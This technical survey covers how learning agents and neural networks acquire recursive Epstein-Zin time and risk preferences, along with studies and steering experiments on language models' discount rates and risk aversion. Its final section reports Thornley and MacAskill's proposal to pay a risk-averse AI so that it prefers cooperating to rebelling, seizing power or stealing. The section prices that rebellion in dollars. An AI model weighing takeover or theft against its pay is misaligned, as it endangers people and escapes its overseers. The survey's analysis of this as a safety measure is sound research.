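The first three functions depend only on the difference x − m. Rules of this kind always produce a translation-invariant certainty equivalent, so the theorem applies to them. A learner that uses such a rule never prefers a plan that brings less total discounted reward than the alternative in every possible event, a mistake that Epstein-Zin agents can make.

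A learner that applies a utility curve to its errors generally learns a different value from the certainty equivalent under that curve. Beggs notes that insurers call the learned value the zero-utility price, and that Pratt distinguished this buying price from the usual certainty equivalent, which is a selling price. Someone with savings of 100 and logarithmic utility would sell the gamble of 50 or 150 for 93.6 but pay only 88.2 to acquire it. A learner that applies log(1 + e/100) to its errors learns 88.2. The two prices agree for every gamble only if the curve is exponential.

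The power form in the last row is not sub-invariant, so the theorem does not guarantee that an agent can learn it. Beggs (2015), in a discussion paper also called *Reference Points and Learning*, shows that this difficulty arises only in problems with many periods. When the agent repeatedly faces the same one-period gamble, its estimate converges for any Ψ that meets the first two assumptions. Over many periods, the next state's value is itself an estimate, and errors in it could grow as they pass backwards. Sub-invariance is sufficient to prevent this but may not be necessary, and Beggs reports numerical results that support this. At γ = 2, for instance, raising future values of 40 and 30 by 1 each raises their certainty equivalent by 1.02, but discounting with β = 0.9 reduces that to about 0.92, so the error still shrinks.

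### Choosing actions

To learn what to do, the agent can keep a separate value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This method, Q-learning, assumes that the agent will act as well as it can from the next state onwards. Beggs's version is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\Psi\Big(\beta\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\ Q(s,a)-R(s,a)\Big)$$

He proves that the values converge to those of the optimal policy if the agent tries every action with at least some fixed positive probability, whatever has happened so far. The agent need not behave well during training. If it takes the best-looking action except for a small share ε of random choices, the probability that it eventually takes the optimal action can be brought as close to 1 as desired by making ε small enough.

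The earlier agent's estimate of a gamble of 50 or 150 was low because of one unlucky draw, and more exploration would have corrected it. A gain-loss learner with λ = ½ also prefers a sure 90 to the gamble, but its estimate stays around 83.3 however often it tries the gamble. Any λ below ⅔ leads to the same choice.

Small gambles can distinguish the gain-loss learner from an agent with a curved utility function. An agent with γ = 2 is more cautious than the learner about an equal chance of 50 or 150, which the agent values at 75. But the agent values an equal chance of 95 or 105 at 99.75, while the learner values that gamble at 98.3. The learner would therefore take a sure 99 over the small gamble, and the agent with γ = 2 would gamble.

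One can also describe the learner as choosing the action with the highest expected gain-loss relative to its reference point. With a reference point of 90, the gamble of 50 or 150 has an expected gain-loss of ½ × 30 − ½ × 40 = −5, while the sure 90 has zero. Beggs contrasts this learner with agents who keep a fixed target, as in the literature on taxi drivers' daily income. An agent with a fixed target may work less on a good day, when effort pays more, because it has already reached the target. The learned reference point V(s) reflects that the day is good, so it is less clear that the learner would work less.

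Beggs presents his results as a behavioural reason to take recursive preferences seriously, since simple agents can acquire them without following any axioms. He acknowledges that his argument assumes, without explaining why, that agents compare outcomes with reference points and weigh gains and losses unequally. The theorem establishes what follows from a given Ψ, but the learner's risk aversion still depends on which Ψ it starts with.

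### General time aggregators

So far, the agent has added today's reward to the certainty equivalent of the future. With another time aggregator W, it can work backwards from its current estimate. For each state s, it finds the number y that solves W(R(s), y) = V(s), which is the certainty equivalent of the future if the estimate is right. It then adjusts V(s) according to Ψ(V(s′), y), which compares the value of the next state with y.

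Beggs proves only local convergence for this rule. If the estimates start close enough to the solution and the early steps are small enough, they converge with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Global convergence is hard to prove because y may not exist. Suppose W is $(x^2 + by^2)^{1/2}$, the reward is 100 and the current estimate is 90. W is at least 100 for any future value, so no y makes it equal 90, and the agent has nothing to compare V(s′) with.

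Beggs concludes that learning can produce general Epstein-Zin preferences, but his conditions exclude the version in common use. They require the aggregator W to change by less than any change in future value. He notes that the power aggregator meets this requirement when its exponent, 1 − ρ, is above 1. ρ must then be negative, which means the agent prefers uneven to smooth consumption.

For positive ρ, the response is $\beta(V/\mu)^\rho$, which exceeds 1 when μ is close enough to zero. At β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, it is below 1 only when V is less than about 23 per cent above μ. The response may well be below 1 near the solution, but the theorem assumes this everywhere. The theorem also requires sub-invariance, which the power certainty equivalent lacks.

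### Preferences that this rule cannot learn

The learning rule works because expected gain-loss is an average over next states. One observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of it, and many small updates average these estimates. The certainty equivalents with this property are exactly the betweenness class of Chew and Dekel.

No choice of Ψ can produce rank-dependent preferences. If the expected gain-loss is zero for two gambles at the same reference point, it is also zero for a coin toss between them, so a gain-loss learner gives all three the same value. The earlier rank-dependent agent breaks this rule because it valued a coin toss between the gamble of 50 or 150 and a sure 79.3 at less than either. The weight this agent gives an outcome depends on the chances of all the worse outcomes, which a learner cannot determine from a single transition.

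Conditional value at risk has the same problem. At τ = 0.75, it gives the gamble a value of 83.3, the same as the learner with halved gains. For a coin toss between the gamble and a sure 83.3, the learner's value is still 83.3, but conditional value at risk drops to 72.2.

Reinforcement learning can produce rank-dependent preferences when an agent learns the whole distribution of future rewards, as the agents of Moghimi and colleagues do, because the agent can then apply any certainty equivalent to that distribution. Beggs says that rank-dependent preferences could not result from reinforcement learning, which is true of rules that store one number per state.

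When rewards are random within the period, the learner applies its certainty equivalent to the sum of the reward and the discounted future value. Beggs shows that its values then converge to a different limit, V(s) = μ(R(s, s′) + βV(s′)), and warns that the resulting preferences are generally not time consistent.

For example, suppose a coin gives the learner a reward of 0 or 10, and a second coin then decides whether its discounted future is worth 27 or 36. If the learner gives gains half the weight of losses, it values the whole prospect at 34.6. Suppose it can also exchange the uncertain future for a sure 30.5 between the two coins. Before the first coin, it plans to refuse, because it values always accepting at only 33.8. Once it has seen the reward, it values the future alone at 30, so it accepts. The designer can avoid this reversal by making the reward part of the next state, so that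 the learner observes it at the start of the next period.

A similar choice arises when rewards are certain, if Ψ depends on more than the error. The agent may compare βV(s′) with V(s) − R(s), as Beggs assumes, or R(s) + βV(s′) with V(s). Only the first comparison gives recursive preferences. With γ = 2, a sure reward of 100 followed by a discounted future value of 50 or 150, equally likely, is worth 100 + 75 = 175 under the first comparison and 187.5 under the second.

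### How much experience learning takes

Beggs's theorem identifies the limit of the estimates but not their rate of convergence. Mortensen and Talebi give bounds on the number of samples needed for recursive optimised certainty equivalents, which include the exponential form and conditional value at risk. Their agent has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The agent samples each state-action pair equally often, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes optimal values for the resulting model. Because the agent stores a model, its certainty equivalent need not satisfy betweenness.

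Suppose there are S states and A actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Up to constants and logarithms, the agent learns all optimal values to within ε with high probability if the number of samples is at least

$$\frac{SA\,\varphi(-H)^2}{\varepsilon^2(1-\beta)^2}, \qquad H=\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

where φ is the concave function that defines the certainty equivalent and H is the largest possible total reward. The value φ(−H) measures how badly the agent regards the largest possible shortfall. To guarantee a policy within ε of the best, the bound grows by a further factor of 1/(1 − β)². At β = 0.9, the formula gives these multiples of the number for a risk-neutral agent:

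| Certainty equivalent | φ(−10) | Samples relative to risk neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −10 | 1 |
| Exponential, θ = 0.1 | −17.2 | 3 |
| Conditional value at risk, τ = 0.5 | −20 | 4 |
| Conditional value at risk, τ = 0.05 | −200 | 400 |
| Exponential, θ = 0.5 | −295 | 870 |

For conditional value at risk, the multiple is 1/τ² at any β. For the exponential form, the multiple rises steeply with the horizon. At β = 0.99 and θ = 0.1, it is about 4.9 million instead of 3.

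These guarantees cover the hardest problems, and many problems need far less. The bound is also not the best possible. For a risk-neutral agent, other researchers have proved bounds proportional to 1/(1 − β)³, while this formula gives 1/(1 − β)⁴ for values and 1/(1 − β)⁶ for policies. Their proofs rely on total reward being a plain sum, so they do not carry over to risk-averse criteria. However, Mortensen and Talebi also prove lower bounds showing that the factor of 1/τ² for conditional value at risk is unavoidable.

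The function φ must be finite everywhere. An agent that values every gamble at its worst possible outcome violates this condition, because its φ is minus infinity for any shortfall, and the agent can't reliably learn those values from samples. If a gamble pays 50 with probability one in a million and 150 otherwise, the agent should value it at 50. But until it has seen the 50, it can't distinguish the gamble from a sure 150, and no fixed number of samples is enough to reveal the worst outcome reliably for every small probability.

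### Bias in sampled certainty equivalents

When a problem is too large for a table of values or probabilities, researchers train neural networks instead. A network's training target usually comes from a few sampled next states. For a risk-neutral agent, the average of the sampled values is an unbiased estimate of the expected value, even with few samples, but the certainty equivalent of the sampled values is a biased estimate of the true certainty equivalent.

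Write the certainty equivalent as $f^{-1}(\mathbb{E}f(V))$, where f is a curve such as 1/V for γ = 2. The obvious, or plug-in, estimate replaces the expectation $M = \mathbb{E}f(V)$ with the average $\hat M$ of f over the sampled values. This average is right in expectation, but $f^{-1}$ is curved, so applying it to a noisy average shifts the result. Peng and Guo (2026), in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility*, give an approximation for the bias:

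$$\tfrac12\,(f^{-1})''(M)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat M)$$

For the gamble of 50 or 150 with γ = 2, the true certainty equivalent is 75:

| Sampled values | Average plug-in estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 87.5 |
| 10 | 77.0 |
| 100 | 75.2 |

With one sample, the estimate is the sampled value, and all risk aversion disappears. For power and exponential certainty equivalents, the plug-in estimate of a risk-averse agent is too high on average, so training makes the agent less cautious than its objective specifies. The bias also accumulates, because each estimate is used in the targets for earlier states. With an additive aggregator, a translation-invariant certainty equivalent and β = 0.9, a constant excess of 2 in each estimate would raise all learned values by 18.

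### Certainty equivalent learning

Peng and Guo respond by giving the certainty equivalent a network of its own. This network takes a state s and an action a and outputs a number $V_c(s,a)$. Training reduces the average of

$$\Big(f\big(V_c(s,a)\big) - \frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G} f\big(V(s'_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

where $s'_1,\dots,s'_G$ are sampled next states. The comparison takes place on the scale of f, where averages are unbiased. The prediction that minimises a squared error is the mean, so $f(V_c)$ approaches $\mathbb{E}f(V)$ and $V_c$ approaches the certainty equivalent, in principle even with G = 1. In the example, the network averages 1/50 and 1/150 to get 1/75, and its output settles at 75.

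This is closely related to Beggs's rule. The loss changes $V_c$ in proportion to the slope of f times the gap between f(V(s′)) and f($V_c$), and this gap is Beggs's gain-loss function for expected utility.

Two other networks represent the value function and the policy, and the algorithm trains the three in turn. It first simulates the current policy with random changes to the actions, because comparing actions requires certainty equivalents for suboptimal actions. It then updates $V_c$, adjusts the policy to increase $W(s, a, V_c(s,a))$, and fits the value network to the result. To keep errors from compounding, the algorithm trains the value network on a slowly changing copy of $V_c$ and updates the policy less often than the other networks. When $f$ is strongly curved, a variant with four networks learns the mean of future value and the deduction for risk separately.

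The best evidence for the method comes from problems with known solutions. In a risk-sensitive control problem with 8 state variables and 4 controls, the learned value function was within 0.1 per cent of the exact one across the tested range. With 100 state variables and 50 controls, it was within 0.01 per cent. These tests varied one state variable at a time and held the others at their long-run levels, so they covered a small part of the 100-dimensional state space.

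In a growth model with an exact solution, the networks' relative error in value was mostly around or below 0.0001, compared with 0.0001 to 0.001 for value iteration on a grid. However, the networks did worse near the lower edge of the grid.

When no exact solution exists, one can still measure how far the learned functions are from satisfying the Bellman equation. This error was below 0.0001 for a business-cycle model with Epstein-Zin preferences and changing volatility, and mostly below 0.0001 for a portfolio problem with γ = 20 and six variables that help predict returns. Peng and Guo stress the need for such checks because training a neural network may stop at a suboptimal solution. They offer no counterpart to Beggs's convergence theorem.

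They call the method the first deep learning algorithm for high-dimensional problems of this kind, but Friedl and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, had already trained networks on a climate model with Epstein-Zin utility and 12 state variables. That study computed the certainty equivalent by numerical integration over three random shocks, an approach that becomes impractical as the number of shocks grows.

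*Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate network for the certainty equivalent but trains the policy differently. At an optimum, a small change in any action should bring no gain, and the algorithm adjusts the policy until it satisfies the equations for this condition. This makes constraints such as a borrowing limit easier to handle, but it requires deriving the equations for each model. The remaining errors are generally between 0.0001 and 0.001, and are larger near binding constraints.

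Sampling causes a bias here as well, because the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. The algorithm instead multiplies two independent estimates of the same error, and the average of that product is the square of the true error.

Both methods compute what an agent with given recursive preferences should do. They need a simulator of the world, while Beggs's learner needs only its own experience. Their small errors are good evidence that networks trained on a recursive objective can learn values that match it closely, at least in economic models whose rules the researchers know.

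### A recursive objective on market data

In *Portfolio Optimization Under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2026) trained agents on daily prices of 110 exchange-traded funds in South Korea. The agents used PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy with the help of a learned value function. Chang compared an Epstein-Zin objective with a discounted sum of returns and with a reward that penalises variance in each period. The results are averages over ten ways of dividing the price history into an earlier part for training and a later part for testing, with the standard deviation across them:

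| Objective | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak | Cumulative return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted returns | 1.22 ± 1.07 | 12.3% ± 4.5 | −6.5% ± 12.1 |
| Mean-variance | 1.43 ± 1.58 | 13.7% ± 9.7 | −3.7% ± 16.3 |
| Epstein-Zin | 2.07 ± 1.04 | 10.4% ± 4.3 | 8.2% ± 12.5 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above a safe rate, divided by the volatility of returns. The Epstein-Zin agent did best on all three measures, but holding equal amounts of every fund, with no learning, gave a Sharpe ratio between 2.3 and 2.7. The Epstein-Zin agent's lead of 0.85 over the discounted agent is also smaller than the spread across the ten divisions. Chang ran each objective once per division and advises caution.

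It is also doubtful that the agent's behaviour closely reflects the preferences in its objective. Chang uses the plug-in estimate of the certainty equivalent and defends it because its error vanishes as the number of samples grows. With a limited number of samples, the agent trains on a less risk-averse objective than its γ suggests, and Chang reports that the results are sensitive to that number. The Epstein-Zin agent's returns were slightly more volatile than the discounted agent's, at 25.1 against 23.4 per cent.

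A trading program consumes nothing, so Chang adds a notional amount of consumption, proportional to wealth, to give the agent a trade-off between present and future. But Chang does not subtract this consumption from wealth. The agent therefore loses nothing tomorrow by consuming more today, and there is little trade-off for the elasticity of substitution to govern.

None of the three objectives is discounted expected utility with a risk-averse utility function. Training an agent with γ = ρ in the same way would have shown whether the improvement came from separating risk from time or just from adding risk aversion.

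## Time and risk preferences in language models' choices

Chang's trading agents had an objective with an explicit γ and ρ. A language model trained to predict text has no such objective, but it still answers when asked whether to take $100 now or $120 in a year. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 treat such answers as choices and fit preference models to them.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score u and picks a token with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where τ is a setting called the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists have long used the same formula for people's choices, with utilities in place of scores. If the model has to answer A or B, then

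$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{u_A-u_B}{\tau}$$

Researchers can read the difference in scores directly from open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, but for closed models they ask the same question many times and count the answers.

The formula holds for any scores, including those of a model that favours the letter A regardless of which option it labels. A preference model is worth fitting only if the scores depend in the right way on what the options offer.

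### Conditions for fitting a preference model

A model's answers should not change with the wording or order of the options. Buchanan and Foster test this by offering the same portfolio under two labels, each of which should get half the probability. They also add a third portfolio that is clearly worse than the other two, which should not change the odds between them. They tested twelve models available in June 2026, all answering with a single token and no written reasoning. Adding the worse portfolio often changed the odds, and the models often favoured one label over the other. But they almost always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and their rankings of three portfolios almost never formed a cycle.

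Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, and that this instability affects choices only near indifference. This complicates estimating γ or β, because certainty equivalents and discount rates are inferred from points of indifference. Averaging over both orders of the options removes a constant bias towards one label, but not a bias that varies with the question.

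Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, are more pessimistic about models that answer without reasoning first. For example, they asked models to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then swapped the options and asked again. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did consistently better on this and other tests of rational choice. The two studies used different models and questions, and Tak and colleagues included moral dilemmas as well as choices about money. They also told the models to maximise money in the tests of continuity and independence, so a good score on those tests may reflect correct arithmetic rather than the model's own preferences.

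A second requirement is that a model should be more likely to choose the later payment when that payment is raised, and less likely when the delay is lengthened. If its answers don't follow this pattern, a discount rate fitted to them doesn't measure a time preference.

A model's stated choices should also match its actions when those actions have consequences. A model might recommend patience in a questionnaire and then spend its whole budget on the first day. The studies by Buchanan and Foster and by Tak and colleagues cannot detect such a mismatch because the models' answers had no consequences.

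### Fitting a discount function

Time preference is usually measured by finding the later payment at which a model switches from taking money now to waiting. *EconEvals* (2025) asks a model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. For each delay, the questions cover interest rates from 1 to 20 per cent, with extra questions near the switching point.

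Suppose a model switches from taking $100 now to waiting a year once the later payment reaches $120. This fits a constant discount factor of 1/1.2, or about 0.83 a year, but it also fits hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2. The predictions differ at longer delays. For a five-year delay, the model would switch at $249 with the constant discount factor and at $200 with hyperbolic discounting. Because answers near the switch are partly random, researchers generally fit a smooth probability of waiting.

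Tak and colleagues use the logistic function σ, which turns any number into a probability:

$$P(\text{later}) = \sigma\big(b_0+b_d\,d+b_r\,r\big)$$

Here $d$ is the delay between the two payments and $r$ is the premium for waiting, as a fraction of the smaller payment. The model is indifferent when the bracket is zero, which happens at a premium of $r=-(b_0+b_d d)/b_r$. For an agent that discounts the future, $b_d$ is negative and $b_r$ is positive, so this premium rises with the delay.

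The questions covered payments of $6 to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the required premium fell as the delay grew, even with thinking switched on. Most of the other models tested also lacked the expected pattern. The clearest exception was the larger Qwen3-8B, although turning its thinking on or off changed the premiums it required. Some questions compared payment today with payment in two weeks, and others compared payment in four weeks with payment in six. A hyperbolic discounter that measures delay from today may answer these differently, but the formula cannot represent that difference because it contains only the gap between the dates.

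Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-item questionnaire on choices between money now and money later. They report discount rates (k) below 0.005 per day for language models, against about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth more than $87 today to the models and about $72 to people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

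They also gave 30 models a set of 960 investment prompts. Each prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years, and some set a deadline. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the main model in the study, nevertheless chose the ten-year option 47 to 53 per cent of the time. The size of the larger payment made almost no difference to its choice, but the order of the options did, although the model gave stable answers when the order changed in prompts without a deadline. A model can therefore pass a test of stability and still ignore a deadline.

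Many models fail this way, but several frontier models, including GPT-5.4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, made the right choice 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude two-way rule that stopped working at longer deadlines. Results from small open-weight models are therefore a poor guide to the strongest systems. Much of this literature uses these small models because researchers can look inside them.

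The wording of the prompt also affects a model's choices. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines the manipulability of a model's time orientation as the change in its choices between prompts that favour the future and prompts that favour the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, chose later payments when the prompt favoured the future, but adapted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for. High manipulability is useful in an assistant that serves both patient and impatient users, but it makes the model's own discount rate harder to determine.

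### Changing time preferences from inside

Other experiments alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that affect its time preference. In one method, they copied a single component's activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed. They found the same group of components, in the middle and upper layers, with several methods.

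They then added a vector that points from short-term towards long-term answers. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. A larger vector made the text worse. Adding the vector worked best at layers 19 to 22, while a simple classifier was best at telling short-term from long-term prompts at layer 26, with 99.2 per cent accuracy. A layer can evidently contain information about time that has little effect on the choice.

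Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, went further by testing whether such steering carries over to another kind of question. They built their steering vector from answers about plans, such as what a team can deliver in the next 30 days or what position it wants in ten years. They then asked Qwen3-32B to choose between one sum now and another later, using eight ratios between the sums, twelve delays from an hour to ten years, and eight scales of payment, for a total of 768 answers at each steering strength.

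Their summary measure is the indifference multiplier, the number of times larger a delayed payment must be before the model waits. Some of the model's choices went back and forth as the ratio rose, so there was no single switching point. Mráz and Shenk instead take the share A of the ratio scale, in logarithms, on which the model takes the money now. With ratios from 1 to 100, the multiplier is $100^A$. This gives the following results for layer 40, averaged over delays:

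| Push | Indifference multiplier | Share choosing the later payment |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly short-term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Strongly long-term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

At a ten-year delay, the multiplier was more than 56 times as high with the short-term push as with the long-term one. Random vectors of the same length had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

The multiplier can be calculated even for a model without preferences. A model that chose every answer by coin toss would have A = ½ and a multiplier of 10 at every delay. But its multiplier would not rise under one push and fall under the opposite one, so the experiment is good evidence that the vector changes something that affects both kinds of question. It is weaker evidence that the vector changes time preference, because the long-term answers were also more abstract and less urgent, as Mráz and Shenk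 note, and the strongest pushes were large compared with the activations they altered.

### Risk without time, and limited budgets

Buchanan and Foster estimate risk aversion from choices between portfolios. They assume that a portfolio's value is its mean return minus b times the mean of its squared return, where b measures risk aversion. One portfolio in their example returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and the other returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. With returns written as fractions, the mean squares are 0.0125 and 0.0544, so an agent should choose the safer portfolio if b is above 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.67. All twelve models turned out to be risk averse, to different degrees. (Fine-tuning could also move a model to a chosen level.)

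With thinking on, Tak and colleagues' Qwen3-4B was close to risk neutral. It took a gamble if the average payoff was above the sure amount and refused it otherwise. The average payoff often had little effect on the choices of models without thinking. The tasks differ too much to conclude that reasoning removes risk aversion, but researchers who estimate a model's γ should report whether it reasoned before answering.

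An agent can also look risk averse or risk seeking because its resources are limited. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that maximise expected total reward but must stop when their budget reaches zero. In one example, an agent has $1 and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always adds $1, while the gold coin is equally likely to add or subtract $10. The gold coin is worse on average, but an agent with $1 can lose only $1.

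With three rounds to play, starting with gold gives an expected final budget of 6.875, compared with 6.5 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, starting with silver is better, at 11 compared with 10, because an agent that goes broke early misses all the later rounds. In other problems, a long horizon makes such an agent refuse a gamble that is better on average. Suppose an assistant with a budget of 10 can either gain 1 for sure or take a gamble that gains 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 20. The gamble gains 7 on average, but with hundreds of rounds left, the assistant does better to build up its budget first. An economist who ignored the budget would wrongly infer a taste for risk in one case and a dislike of it in the other.

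Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin problem to five language models and told them to maximise expected returns. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. With three rounds, the reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7) chose gold when told to think as long as they needed, and silver when told to think little. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. They present these results as a qualitative illustration without statistical weight. Because the prompt supplied the goal, the choice of gold shows that the reasoning models could work out the consequences of a risk-neutral objective, but not that they like risk.

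### Why separate questions cannot identify a recursive model

A language model could pass every test so far, with answers that give a clear discount function and a clear γ, and still not be an Epstein-Zin agent. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (2024) explains that choices without risk reveal only an Epstein-Zin agent's time aggregator, while a gamble that resolves at once with nothing afterwards reveals only its risk aversion. Neither kind of choice shows how the agent combines the two.

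Even the time aggregator is only partly identified by the money questions above. If $100 is a small addition to a much larger income, the agent's utility is almost linear in it, so a choice between $100 now and $120 later reveals the agent's discount rate but not ρ. Measuring ρ requires choices between smooth and uneven paths of total consumption.

Now take three agents with β = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 2. The first has Epstein-Zin preferences, and the second has Selden's. The third first works out the value of each complete path and then takes the certainty equivalent across paths. All three rank sure paths in the same way and value a one-period gamble of 50 or 150 at 75, so separate questions about time and risk cannot tell them apart. They disagree when a problem involves both:

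| Prospect | Epstein-Zin | Selden | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, then 50 or 150; coin seen at date 2 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 91.7 |
| 100, then 50 or 150; coin seen at date 1 | 91.7 | 87.1 | 91.7 |
| 50 or 150 at each date, a fresh coin each time | 79.0 | 75.0 | 83.2 |
| 50 or 150, one coin for both dates | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

Only the Epstein-Zin agent cares when it sees the coin, and only Selden's agent does not care whether one coin decides both dates.

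### A joint test

The table suggests an experiment in which choices between sure consumption paths are used to estimate β and ρ, and choices between gambles that resolve at once are used to estimate γ. With no free parameters left, the Epstein-Zin formula then predicts how much the model should give up to learn outcomes early and how much it should dislike a persistent risk. The experiment has to vary when uncertainty resolves because, as *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) notes, a recursive agent that separates risk preferences from time preferences must care about that timing. The natural null hypothesis is expected utility, which is ρ = γ in the notation of *The Endogenous Grid Method for Epstein-Zin Preferences* (2026) and predicts indifference in both comparisons.

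Such an experiment could give surprising results for a model whose reasoning leads it to make risk-neutral choices. If γ is 0 and ρ is 0.5, the first prospect in the table is worth 100 when the coin is flipped late and 98.3 when it is flipped early, so an Epstein-Zin agent with these parameters would pay to avoid early news. If the model instead reports indifference because the news is useless, its answer is sensible but contradicts the formula.

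As in the laboratory tests on people, the prompt should fix consumption at each date and rule out saving and borrowing. It should also specify whose consumption is at stake, since a language model consumes nothing. The predicted differences are only a few per cent, which puts the choices near indifference, where Buchanan and Foster found answers least stable. An experimenter would therefore have to ask each question in both orders and in several wordings, and check that the answers vary less between wordings than between early and late news.

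Two searches of research preprints found no study that has run this test on a language model or estimated Epstein-Zin parameters from its choices, though one may have been published elsewhere.

### Imitation or disposition

A sceptic can argue that a language model has no preferences to estimate and only reproduces what people write about money. Some of the evidence fits this view well. Tak and colleagues found that models told to act frightened almost never gambled, and the written reasoning shows that the models chose what they inferred a frightened person would choose. In one trace without any emotional instruction, a model choosing between $20 and $30 considers whether an AI can have preferences and which answer the user expects before it picks $30.

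But the models do not simply copy human choices. They discount less steeply than people. Tak and colleagues also found that models set lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, the reverse of the usual human pattern. Qwen3-4B's prices averaged $5.17 for selling and $7.89 for buying. A sceptic can reply that training text reflects shoppers' habits but also includes finance textbooks, which recommend patience and expected value. This reply is hard to refute, because imitation of varied enough text could explain almost any answer.

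The steering experiments are the best evidence for a disposition, something inside the model that influences a range of choices. A vector built from answers about planning changed answers about money, which would be odd if the model learned to imitate answers to each kind of question separately. Mráz and Shenk also tried the vector on 180 travel-planning tasks. Steering moderately toward the long term raised the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed, while steering toward the short term or very strongly toward the long term lowered it. These tasks are closer to action than a questionnaire, but they measure plan quality rather than patience.

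The two views are compatible. A model could acquire a disposition by imitating text and then apply it to decisions that people delegate to it. Someone whose money the model invests needs to know whether an estimate from one task predicts choices in another, regardless of where the disposition came from. The steering results show that a change carries over between tasks, but they don't show that the unmodified model has the same discount rate in both. One could test whether it does by estimating k from money questions and using it to predict how the same model, as an agent, divides a limited budget between quick and slow projects. The deadline experiment gives reason to expect a poor match for small models, since Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had a stable preference between two payments but still chose the one that would arrive too late about half the time.

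## Training risk aversion over discounted wealth

The language models of the last section had whatever attitudes to time and risk their training happened to give them. Thornley and MacAskill propose that AI companies deliberately train in one such attitude, a strong aversion to risk in money, computing power and other resources. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they recommend the utility function

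$$u(w) = 1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

where α is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. Wealth w is what the agent owns plus the present discounted value of its future payments. The proposal differs from risk-averse reinforcement learning, which makes an agent cautious about its total reward, a score that trainers use to adjust it. As a footnote to the forum version of *Risk-Averse AIs* explains, the aim here is caution about resources themselves.

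Training an AI to be risk-averse is meant to limit the damage if it ends up with goals that its developers did not intend. Such an AI might try to seize power because it has no better way to pursue those goals. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying it and letting it spend the money largely as it likes, so that it has something to lose. This would not work with a risk-neutral AI, which would want more than half the universe to give up a 50 per cent chance of taking over all of it. A risk-averse AI whose utility levels off as its wealth grows would accept far less.

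### The price of cooperation

Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar and a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success. Success brings unlimited wealth, with a utility of 1, and failure leaves the AI with nothing, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it believes there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. It cooperates if

$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x > \frac{1}{0.01}\log\frac{0.51}{0.01}\approx 393.18$$

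Thornley and MacAskill's answer is about $394. This is the present value of roughly 10 cents a day forever, at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. For a model that writes 100 tokens a second, that daily amount is about 1.2 cents per million tokens.

With p for the chance of payment and q for the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the general condition is x > (1/α) log(p/(p − q)). With q at 50 per cent, trust matters much more than the size of the prize:

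| Chance of payment | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $81 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 51% | $393 |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% or less | no payment is enough |

A higher α lowers the price but makes petty theft more attractive. Thornley and MacAskill compare the 51 per cent chance of $394 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with stealing $10. At α = 0.01 the AI cooperates, but above about 0.07 it would steal. A much lower α can still work if the company pays more. At α = 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about bets of $1,000, and its price is about $3.9 million, or around $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think the labour of a very capable AI could be worth that much.

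### Why absolute risk aversion should be constant

The exponential form is translation invariant, so the agent's existing wealth does not affect its choices. An independent risk elsewhere in its finances does not affect them either, because it multiplies the exponential term of every option by the same factor. No other kind of risk aversion has this property, and Thornley and MacAskill value it because an AI will not become more willing to take risks as it accumulates money.

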